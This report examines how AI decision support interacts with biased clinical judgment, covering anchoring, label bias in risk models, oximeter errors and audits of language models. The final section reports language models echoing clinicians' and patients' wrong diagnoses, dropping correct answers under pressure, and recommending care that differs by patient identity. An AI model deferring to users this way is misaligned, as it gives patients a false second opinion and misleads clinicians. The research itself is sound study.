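# AI Decision Support and Biased Clinical Judgment

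## Clinicians' errors and the point where AI advice enters

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk score, a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals have used statistical versions of it for decades. Since 2024 many physicians have also begun to consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language.

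The case for AI decision support rests on how often clinicians make mistakes without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, cites two estimates for the United States. One puts the rate of diagnostic error in outpatient care at about 5 percent, or 12 million adults a year. The other attributes about 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year to diagnostic error, with fifteen conditions accounting for more than half of them. A system that prompted clinicians to consider those conditions at the right moment could in principle prevent much of this harm. Whether it does so in practice depends on who reads the advice and what kind of mistake they were about to make.

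### Kinds of clinical error

Anchoring is an error of reasoning in which a clinician fixes on an early piece of information and adjusts too little when later evidence points elsewhere. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for it in 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Shortness of breath can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit, and in 4.1 percent of cases this note named heart failure. Physicians tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of those visits and 13.4 percent of the others, after adjustment for recorded differences between the patients. When they did test, they tested about 15 minutes later if the note named heart failure.

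Within 30 days, physicians had diagnosed clots in 1.2 percent of the patients whose note named heart failure and in 1.1 percent of the rest, a difference well within chance, so a lower rate of clots did not justify testing the first group less. During the emergency visit, however, physicians found clots in only 0.08 percent of that group, against 0.23 percent of the rest, so some diagnoses came late. Ly and colleagues call this consistent with anchoring but do not claim that it proves anchoring. Patients may have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart failure was getting worse, and the nurse may have known things that are not in the record.

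*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that an anchor can also help when it is a well-founded base rate, meaning the known frequency of a disease among similar patients. This matters for decision support because a risk score shown before the examination is itself an early piece of information. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and attempts to train clinicians out of their biases have had inconsistent results.

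Other errors harm some patients more than others. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, reads too high on darker skin. A Black patient with a reading of 94 percent may have a true level of 91 percent or lower, according to *How a biased medical device is widening the racial health gap*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. At the same reading, a Black patient needs follow-up care more than a white patient does, so giving both the same care would leave the Black patient undertreated. Alsan, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) examined 3.5 million emergency visits by veterans and found that Black patients received less follow-up care, including less supplemental oxygen, than white patients with the same reading.

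The evidence on pain relief is less settled. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women with abdominal pain waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for a first dose, although they differed little in triage category, pain score or final diagnosis. Many studies show a similar disadvantage for women, but *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* also cites emergency departments where researchers found no difference or found that women received more pain relief. This report uses "group gap" to mean the difference in accuracy or treatment between two groups of patients with the same medical need.

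Clinicians are also inconsistent. Two of them may judge the same patient differently, and one physician may judge a case differently at the end of a long shift, since vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through six written patient cases, and blinded experts scored their reasoning. Among physicians who had only conventional reference material, the middle half of the scores ran from 63 to 84 percent. This range only roughly indicates how much physicians disagree, because some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the cases.

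Inconsistency calls for a different remedy from anchoring or unequal care. Combining several clinicians' opinions tends to cancel out inconsistent errors, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. A conventional risk model returns the same number for the same data, so physicians who follow it will agree with one another more. If the number is wrong, they will all make the same error in every hospital that uses the model.

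### What the clinician sees

A risk score reaches the clinician as a number or an alert. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A nurse or physician who sees alerts one patient at a time has little chance of noticing this pattern, because it is visible only across many patients.

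Image classifiers analyze X-rays, scans, and live video from inside the bowel. They show the clinician a mark around a suspicious spot or suggest a category, such as a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to rate mammograms. The clinician can easily check a mark by looking at the spot. Some systems for diabetic eye disease deliver a result without a specialist reading the image. These fall outside the definition used here because they replace a decision instead of supporting one.

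An LLM answers a physician's question or case description with a few paragraphs of prose. OpenEvidence, the most closely studied product in American use, retrieves passages from curated medical sources and cites them in its answers, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. The citations help a physician confirm a dose or a guideline, but a proposed diagnosis is harder to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. Sánchez suggests this may be why physicians gain less from LLMs than from marks on images, though the explanation is so far untested.

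The reported share of physicians who use these tools depends a good deal on the survey question. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February with 1,692 US physicians, reports a headline figure of 81 percent for "awareness or use". This figure combines the 72 percent who had at least one AI application in their practice with another 9 percent who were unsure what their practice offered. Much of the use is paperwork. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, while 17 percent of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024.

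Later figures are higher. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. The company behind the survey, Doximity, sells software to physicians and has an interest in the result. Usage logs are more reliable. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes an analysis of OpenEvidence use by 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the clinicians' 270 million queries, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they need help most and are probably least able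 to spot a wrong answer.

Hospitals are also building AI into the systems staff already use, so its advice reaches clinicians who did not look for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals had generative AI in their electronic patient record systems in 2024.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians. It takes two forms. A clinician may act on wrong advice, as when software rates a harmless shadow on a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist calls the woman back for a biopsy. In experiments, radiologists at every level of experience have followed false suggestions. A clinician may also miss what the system did not flag, because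 the radiologist can take an unmarked image to be clean and search it less carefully. In a small test that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71 percent of certain cancers on their own, but only 39 percent when they used software that had missed those cancers.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove either. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a physician alone is right in 80, a physician who always defers to the model will repeat all ten of its mistakes and still do better than before. If she always ignores it, she avoids automation bias but gains no accuracy. Considerable scepticism was reasonable with the sepsis alerts, since seven in eight were false. To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher has to know when the advice was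 right and what the clinician would have decided without it.

### When advice amplifies an error and when it corrects one

By the same comparison, AI advice amplifies a bias if the error or group gap is larger with the advice than without it, and corrects the bias if the error or gap is smaller. In the emergency visits above, a nurse's mention of heart failure was associated with a drop of 4.6 percentage points in testing for clots. If a hospital introduced a clot-risk score and nothing else changed, the score would have corrected the anchoring if the drop shrank to 2 points, and amplified it if the drop grew to 7.

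AI advice is judged against the decisions clinicians make without it, rather than against flawless care. A biased model can therefore reduce bias if it is less biased than the clinicians and they follow its advice. An unbiased model can increase bias if physicians accept its advice more readily for some patients than for others. Testing the model alone cannot show whether either effect will occur, so Sánchez's review excludes studies that measured only an algorithm's performance on old data, with no clinician involved.

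Accuracy and the gap between groups can also change independently. In this example with invented figures, a hospital might buy any of three systems, and it has 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B, all with the same medical need. Each cell gives the number of patients physicians diagnose correctly.

| | Group A | Group B | Group gap | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80 | 70 | 10 | 150 of 200 |
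| System 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 170 of 200 |
| System 2 | 95 | 75 | 20 | 170 of 200 |
| System 3 | 85 | 82 | 3 | 167 of 200 |

Every system helps both groups. System 1 leaves the gap between them unchanged, System 2 doubles it, and System 3 nearly closes it. A buyer who looked only at the combined total would see no difference between Systems 1 and 2 and would rank System 3 last, even though group B does best under System 3.

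System 1 leaves the gap between the groups unchanged in percentage points but increases the ratio of their error rates. Without advice, physicians misdiagnose 20 patients in group A and 30 in group B, so the error rate in B is one and a half times that in A. With System 1, the errors fall to 10 and 20, and the rate in B is twice that in A. An analyst could therefore accurately report either that the disparity stayed the same or that it grew, depending on the measure. Here, "group gap" always means the difference in percentage points.

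Overall accuracy is most misleading when one group is small. If 900 patients belong to group A and 100 to group B, and a system raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent in A but lowers it from 70 to 60 percent in B, accuracy across all patients still rises from 79 to 87 percent, and the hospital would record a clear success even though group B is worse off.

### From records to learning

Advice is one step in a process that runs from records to a model, advice, a decision, an outcome, and what people and software learn from that outcome. Suppose a hospital builds a model that recommends supplemental oxygen. Its records contain fingertip oxygen readings that run too high for Black patients, and past decisions by physicians who gave those patients less oxygen. The model learns from both, and may come to rate a Black patient's need below that of a white patient whose blood oxygen is just as low.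 The physician sees this estimate on the screen as advice, weighs it against what she sees at the bedside, and decides. The patient then recovers or gets worse, but the hospital finds out the true oxygen level only if someone orders an arterial blood test. Physicians may order that test less often for Black patients, a problem that SIEPR notes in earlier research on the fingertip device. The physician learns from the outcomes she happens to see, and the developers retrain the model on new records, which include decisions its advice influenced.

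## How past care shapes what a model learns to predict

To build a risk model, developers take the records of past patients and choose one recorded quantity, called the label, for the model to predict. The records often lack what a hospital most wants to know, such as how much help a patient needs, so developers substitute a recorded quantity, called a proxy label, such as a bill or a radiologist's grade. If clinicians spent less on one group of patients, or diagnosed its illnesses less often, the proxy reflects those differences, and the model learns to predict them.

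### True need and recorded need

The relation between the two fits in one line:

L = N + e_g

The label in a patient's record can be written as L = N + e_g, where N is the patient's true need and e_g is an error whose average depends on the patient's group, g. If the error averaged zero in every group, it would make the model's predictions less precise without favoring anyone, and more records would help. An error that averages below zero in one group is harder to remove. A model fitted in the usual way predicts the average label among patients with similar data, so it learns the average error along with the need, and more records only help it learn that error more precisely.

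Suppose that groups A and B are equally ill, but a health system spends 1,000 dollars a year per unit of need on patients in group A and 800 dollars on patients in group B. If developers count each 1,000 dollars of spending as one unit of need, the label is exact for group A but understates need by 20 percent for group B. A program of extra care then enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least 4,000 dollars.

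| True need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,400 | Neither |
| 4 | $4,000 | $3,200 | Group A only |
| 5 | $5,000 | $4,000 | Both |
| 6 | $6,000 | $4,800 | Both |

The program admits patients in group A once their need reaches level 4, but patients in group B only once it reaches level 5. If each group has 100 patients at every level in the table, the program takes 300 from group A and 200 from group B. It leaves out the 100 group B patients at level 4, who are exactly as ill as the 100 group A patients it accepts at that level.

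The model's predictions in this example match the next year's bills exactly in both groups. Hiding the group from the model would not help. A patient from A with need 4 and a patient from B with need 5 both cost 4,000 dollars last year and will cost the same this year, so a model that sees only last year's bill gives them the same score. An investigator cannot detect the problem from bills alone, because a group that gets 20 percent less care for the same illness has the same bills as a group that is 20 percent healthier. Telling these apart requires a measure of need that does not come from spending.

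### Predicted cost as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had such a measure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied commercial software that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The large academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care physicians to consider the program for patients above the 55th.

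The researchers linked the scores to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

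Black and white patients with scores in the top 5 percent went on to have similar costs, at $35,541 and $34,059 a year respectively, so the software treated the groups alike by the standard its developer had chosen. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

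Cost did not track illness in the same way for Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Black patients' care cost $8,442 on average, so the shortfall was roughly 18 percent, close to the 20 percent in the invented example. They had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some patients from seeking care, because of transport or work, and that distrust and discrimination affect what happens when patients do see a physician. Their data do not show how much each factor contributes.

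To estimate how many people the software passed over, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The swaps relied on health data that no hospital would have in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels and compared the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

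| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the program partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable on its face and that nonprofit hospitals and government agencies had also chosen to do it.

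Physicians could have undone some of the bias when they reviewed the patients the software referred to them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. The researchers credit physicians with correcting a small part of the bias, but by their own test a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

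The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and training method but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### How the error gets through the inputs

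A biased label does the most damage when the model can infer from its other data which patients the bias affects. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care management program and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies. In the spending example, suppose the model no longer sees last year's bill and gets only an accurate list of each patient's illnesses. With equal numbers from both groups at each level of need, the average cost is 900 dollars per unit of need, and the model predicts 3,600 dollars for everyone with need 4. Its cost predictions are now wrong for every patient, but it ranks patients by need without favoring either group. A cutoff of 3,600 dollars would admit patients from both groups at need 4. Last year's bill improved the cost predictions because it reflected the shortfall in group B's care.

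*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on the same mechanism in medical images. The researchers relabeled a random 25 percent of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, as if physicians had missed the diagnosis. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. When the images revealed little about a patient's group, the models trained on corrupted labels lost little accuracy, because they learned what the disease looks like from the correctly labeled patients and applied it to everyone. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart, the more accuracy it lost on the underdiagnosed group.

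The correctly labeled group was mostly unharmed. In one experiment that divided patients by sex, the model became less accurate for that group too. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, leaving fewer images to learn each rule from. Deleting race or sex from a data table therefore offers limited protection, since a scan or billing history may contain enough information to infer it.

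### Patients' reports of knee pain

A label can also leave out what specialists don't know how to see. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and is based on studies of white British patients. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might explain the extra pain, or the grade might miss damage inside the knee. The explanation matters for treatment because surgery can help only with the damage. A model that learned to reproduce radiologists' grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would miss any damage that the grades miss.

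In 2021 two researchers from the cost study and three colleagues tried a different label. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported. They used 25,049 X-ray observations of 2,877 people for training and tested the network on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this difference by 9 percent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43 percent, to 6.1. The score also explained more of the differences by income and education than the grade did.

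Reported pain also contains errors. If Black patients lived under more stress, and stress makes pain worse, they would report more pain than other patients whose knees were in the same condition. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so pain that left no trace in the image could affect the score only if the network detected the patient's race from the image and raised the score accordingly. To test for this, the team adjusted for race, income and education, and found that the score predicted pain nearly as well as before. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group they examined. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade in explaining the racial difference in pain fell by about half.

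Later work on the same collection of X-rays gives reason for caution. According to Dartmouth Health, researchers trained models to predict from a knee X-ray whether someone avoids beer or refried beans. Nothing in a knee shows this, but the models scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models can do this by picking up incidental patterns, an error known as shortcut learning. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between the clinical centers that took the X-rays, so a model might predict an outcome by recognizing the center.

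The 2021 team had partly anticipated this objection. They retrained the network on four of the five centers and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each center. On average, it still explained 31 percent of the racial difference in pain, against 7 percent for the radiologists' grade. Recognizing the center may have contributed to the original 43 percent but cannot account for most of it. Still, nobody has identified what the network detects in the knee, and its score explains only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 percent for the grade.

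The choice between the two measures could affect who gets an operation. In a simulation, the team counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if the patient had severe pain and the image showed severe arthritis. Replacing the grade with the network's score raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11 to 22 percent. The team could not tell from the data whether those patients would have done well after surgery.

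Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of ordinary hospital records. Of 33,553 patients with knee arthritis at a US academic health system, 20,030 had a pain score from around the time of their X-ray. The researchers used software to sort these patients into three clusters by age, pain, arthritis grade and other illnesses. One cluster had a typical pain score of 8 out of 10 despite only moderate damage on the X-ray, and 54 percent of its patients were Black. The cluster with the most damage had a typical pain score of 4 out of 10, and 29 percent of its patients were Black.

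Patients in the high-pain cluster were slower to receive a knee replacement than those in the high-damage cluster, even after adjustment for pain, grade, age, sex and race. This supports the worry that surgeons rely more on the image than on the patient's pain, although some patients may have declined surgery. It does not show that the pain comes from damage the grade misses. The software sorted patients partly by pain, so a high-pain cluster is unsurprising.

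### Errors in the measuring device

Labels taken from instrument readings can carry the same kind of group-dependent error, even though they do not depend on a physician's opinion or a patient's account. The fingertip oximeter, for example, tends to read too high on darker skin. If developers use its readings as both input and label, ordinary testing will miss the fault. A model that predicts tomorrow's reading from today's may match the device closely for every group while overstating the blood oxygen of Black patients. Developers have to check the readings against an independent measurement, as in the 2020 comparison with arterial blood that Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* describes.

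A newer example is sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics grade it by the number of these events per hour, and often count a weakened breath only if blood oxygen also drops. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared this count with the events visible in airflow. Scoring by oxygen identified roughly 20 percent fewer of those events in Black participants than in white participants.

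An error of that size can change a diagnosis. Clinics commonly separate mild from moderate apnea at 15 events an hour. A breathing pattern that produced a count of 18 in a white patient would produce about 14 in a Black patient, whose apnea would be graded as mild. A model trained on these grades would learn to rate the same breathing as less serious in Black patients whenever its inputs reflected the difference.

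In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations for stricter testing of oximeters. Its 2013 guidance had suggested testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, two of them with dark skin. According to MedTech Dive, the draft raises the minimum to 150 people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. Manufacturers have often ignored such advice. In a study of FDA clearance documents reported by Sleep Review, only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color.

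The FDA's new text, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, is also nonbinding, and the agency's page on the devices still lists it as a draft. Some manufacturers are acting anyway. 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse* reports that Medtronic has received clearance for a processor that the company says gives more consistent readings across skin tones.

Better oximeters will not correct the readings that hospitals have already stored, and they may complicate the records for a while. If a hospital replaces its devices one ward at a time, a reading of 94 percent will reflect different oxygen levels on different wards, even for the same patient. A model will treat the two readings as equal unless someone recorded which device took them.

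### Whether a better label is enough

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases "are fixable" by changing the labels rather than the statistical method. Their 84 percent reduction in measured bias is strong evidence that a better label helps a great deal. But they measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions, which are counted only after a clinician has diagnosed them, so the result is weaker evidence that the bias has nearly gone.

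Suppose the health system in the spending example switches from predicting cost to predicting the number of diagnosed conditions, and admits patients at a recorded need of 4. If clinicians miss a tenth of the illness in group B, patients in that group get in only at a true need of about 4.4. The gap between the groups shrinks from one unit to about 0.4, but an auditor who measured need by the same diagnoses would find no gap.

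*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable, and lists poor care and barriers to access among the reasons that medical data miss illness in vulnerable groups. The errors also vary by disease, so a label that works equally well for all groups in one disease may be less accurate for some groups in another. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites a comparison which found that the accuracy of widely used methods for identifying pneumonia and sepsis from electronic records differed by gender, race and ethnicity.

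Illness is also an imperfect guide to who would benefit from the care management program, though health systems assume that the people who would benefit are those with the greatest needs. A less ill patient who keeps missing medication may gain much more from the program than a very ill patient for whom another appointment would do little. Even a perfect count of illnesses would rank these patients in the wrong order for a program meant to help those who would benefit from it.

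The more practical safeguard is to check a label against a second measure whose errors have different causes. Cost and diagnosis counts are poor checks on each other because both rise with every visit to a physician, and so are low for people who rarely go. An airflow sensor is a good check on an oximeter because skin color does not affect it. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results this way to confirm the pattern they saw in diagnoses, although these results exist only for patients whom someone decided to test.

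Checks of this kind take time. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* reports that an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image. At that rate, labeling 500 images takes between 17 and 125 hours. If one patient in ten belongs to group B, a random sample of 500 will contain only about 50 images from that group, enough to detect only a large error.

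## How patient descriptions and physicians' guesses sway language models

A conventional risk model uses a fixed list of inputs, but an LLM uses whatever text it is given. That text may include the patient's race and housing, an error a colleague wrote down last year, and the physician's own guess about the diagnosis. Each of these can change the LLM's advice.

### One case, many patients

Researchers test how a patient's identity affects a model's answers with a counterfactual audit. They take one case and make copies that differ only in the words describing the patient. One copy might describe a 38-year-old Black woman with sudden pain in her left side, and another a 38-year-old white man with the same pain, pulse and urine test result. They send every copy to the model, usually several times, and compare the answers. Researchers can't isolate the effect of identity as well with hospital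 records, because real patients from two groups differ in many ways at once.

Omar and colleagues published one of the largest audits of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and no further testing more often for patients with low incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often if the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models, and that mental health recommendations were six to seven times as frequent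 for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups.

Many of these differences are toward more care, unlike the spending gap that distorted the care management software. More care can still do harm, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a patient with chest pain who gets a psychiatric assessment first may wait longer for a heart test.

### Audits of newer models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less bias. In November they tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on six acute-pain cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset. They presented each case with patients of four races and two sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant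 after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favored Black patients.

Their design also shows how an audit can find bias where there is none. An LLM may answer the same question differently when asked again, and the rate at which this happens is called the noise floor. Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid 18 percent of the time when an identical prompt was repeated, and 19 percent of the time when the patient's race or sex was also changed. An auditor who had only the second figure might report that race or sex altered nearly a fifth of opioid decisions.

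Names can also distort tests for racial bias. Models may answer more cautiously when a prompt states race outright, so Young and Matthews also ran versions that gave only a name. In those versions, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Compared with the other, Todd Walsh, the other groups scored only 0.01 points higher. Had they used only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of that name for an effect of race.

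The study does not rule out bias in opioid decisions. The first part used only four small models and six cases, and could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. The researchers also did not analyze the models' written explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that audits should examine these explanations, because a model may give the same answer for two patients but add an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or likelihood of taking medication. A physician who reads that assumption may see the case differently.

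Race and sex may also matter less than social circumstances. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that was checked against patients' outcomes. Homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that mentioning current or past substance use changed one model's triage level in 26 percent of cases, mostly to a less urgent one. But stating that the patient used no substances changed it in 13 percent, so perhaps half of the effect came from raising the subject at all.

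Results on patient sex depend on what researchers count. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model gave a less urgent score about 2.1 percent more often when the same patient was described as a woman. *EQUITRIAGE* itself swapped patients' gender in tests of five models and found that the score changed in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs. Only the Bordeaux figure shows a disadvantage for women. The larger figures measure how unstable the scores are, because they include changes in both directions as well as random variation.

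### When a difference is medically justified

Some differences in care between groups are medically justified. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain usually needs a pregnancy test. A homeless patient with an infection may need a hospital bed when someone with housing could recover at home. But neither sex nor housing would justify rating the pain of a broken thigh bone differently.

A patient's identity can reasonably change the probability of a disease before diagnosis, but it should matter much less once a test has confirmed the disease or ruled it out. An auditor can therefore run each case with and without the decisive test result and compare the model's answers across patient identities. Different disease rates may explain a gap that disappears when the prompt includes the result, but they cannot explain one that remains. Young and Matthews made a simpler check of this kind when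 they dropped their sickle cell case, which concerns a disease more common among Black people, and reached the same conclusions.

Differences in disease rates between groups are a poor justification for a model that exaggerates them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues examined 36,000 vignettes and found racial and gender stereotypes about disease in two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

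Omar and colleagues compared the models with physicians, and UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what physicians would recommend. That is evidence against a medical justification for the differences. Agreement with physicians would be weaker evidence for one, because a model could agree with them by copying their undertreatment of a group.

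### How the physician's hypothesis comes back as advice

A physician who consults an LLM often tells it what she suspects. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of this using 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times per case under each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with mistakes an inexperienced clinician might make. They instructed the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

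The models still copied from the expert's list. When they were given it, 93.5 percent of their answers shared at least three diagnoses with it, compared with 65.8 percent when they were not. The list also made the correct diagnosis appear 20.4 percentage points more often, although some of this gain was simple copying. The flawed list made the correct diagnosis appear 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-4o also repeated, in at least one run, 78 percent of the mistaken steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

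Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When a model had chosen the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o switched 97 percent of the time, while versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched 6 to 7 percent of the time. Resisting bad arguments does not prove that a model can tell them from good ones. When the same GPT-5 versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched in only about 27 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for GPT-4o.

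Patients' theories can have a similar effect, and physicians may pass them on. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient insist on a diagnosis over three turns without adding any medical information. Across 1,391 cases, the nine models adopted a wrong belief in 23.2 percent of conversations. The two newest commercial models did better. When the patient proposed a close but wrong alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7 percent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent of these conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested.

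### From an anchored summary to an echoed diagnosis

The emergency visits for shortness of breath described earlier offer a way to follow the process through one invented case.

1. A triage nurse records "heart failure" for a 70-year-old man who is short of breath. The physician settles on worsening heart failure, but he has a blood clot in the lung.
2. She types a summary for an LLM. It mentions his heart failure, breathlessness and swollen legs. It omits that one leg is much more swollen than the other and that he spent last week in bed, since neither seemed important to her. She adds "probably heart failure, possibly pneumonia" and asks for an independent opinion.
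3. The model puts heart failure first and pneumonia second, explains how the symptoms fit, and suggests a drug to remove fluid. A clot comes last on the list.
4. The physician reads a detailed argument for her own diagnosis, counts it as a second opinion, and sees less reason to order a scan.

The physician chose the facts and put heart failure at the top, but the answer looks independent because it uses new wording and gives reasons she did not supply. Lopez and colleagues point out that clinicians can see open agreement, whereas copied content appears as the model's own analysis.

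Suppose that before asking, she thinks heart failure is 70 percent likely and a clot 30 percent, and considers no other diagnosis. A colleague who examined the patient separately would say "heart failure" in 80 percent of heart failure cases and 20 percent of clot cases. The colleague's agreement is therefore four times as likely if she is right, so it raises the odds of heart failure from 7:3 to 28:3, and the probability from 70 to about 90 percent.

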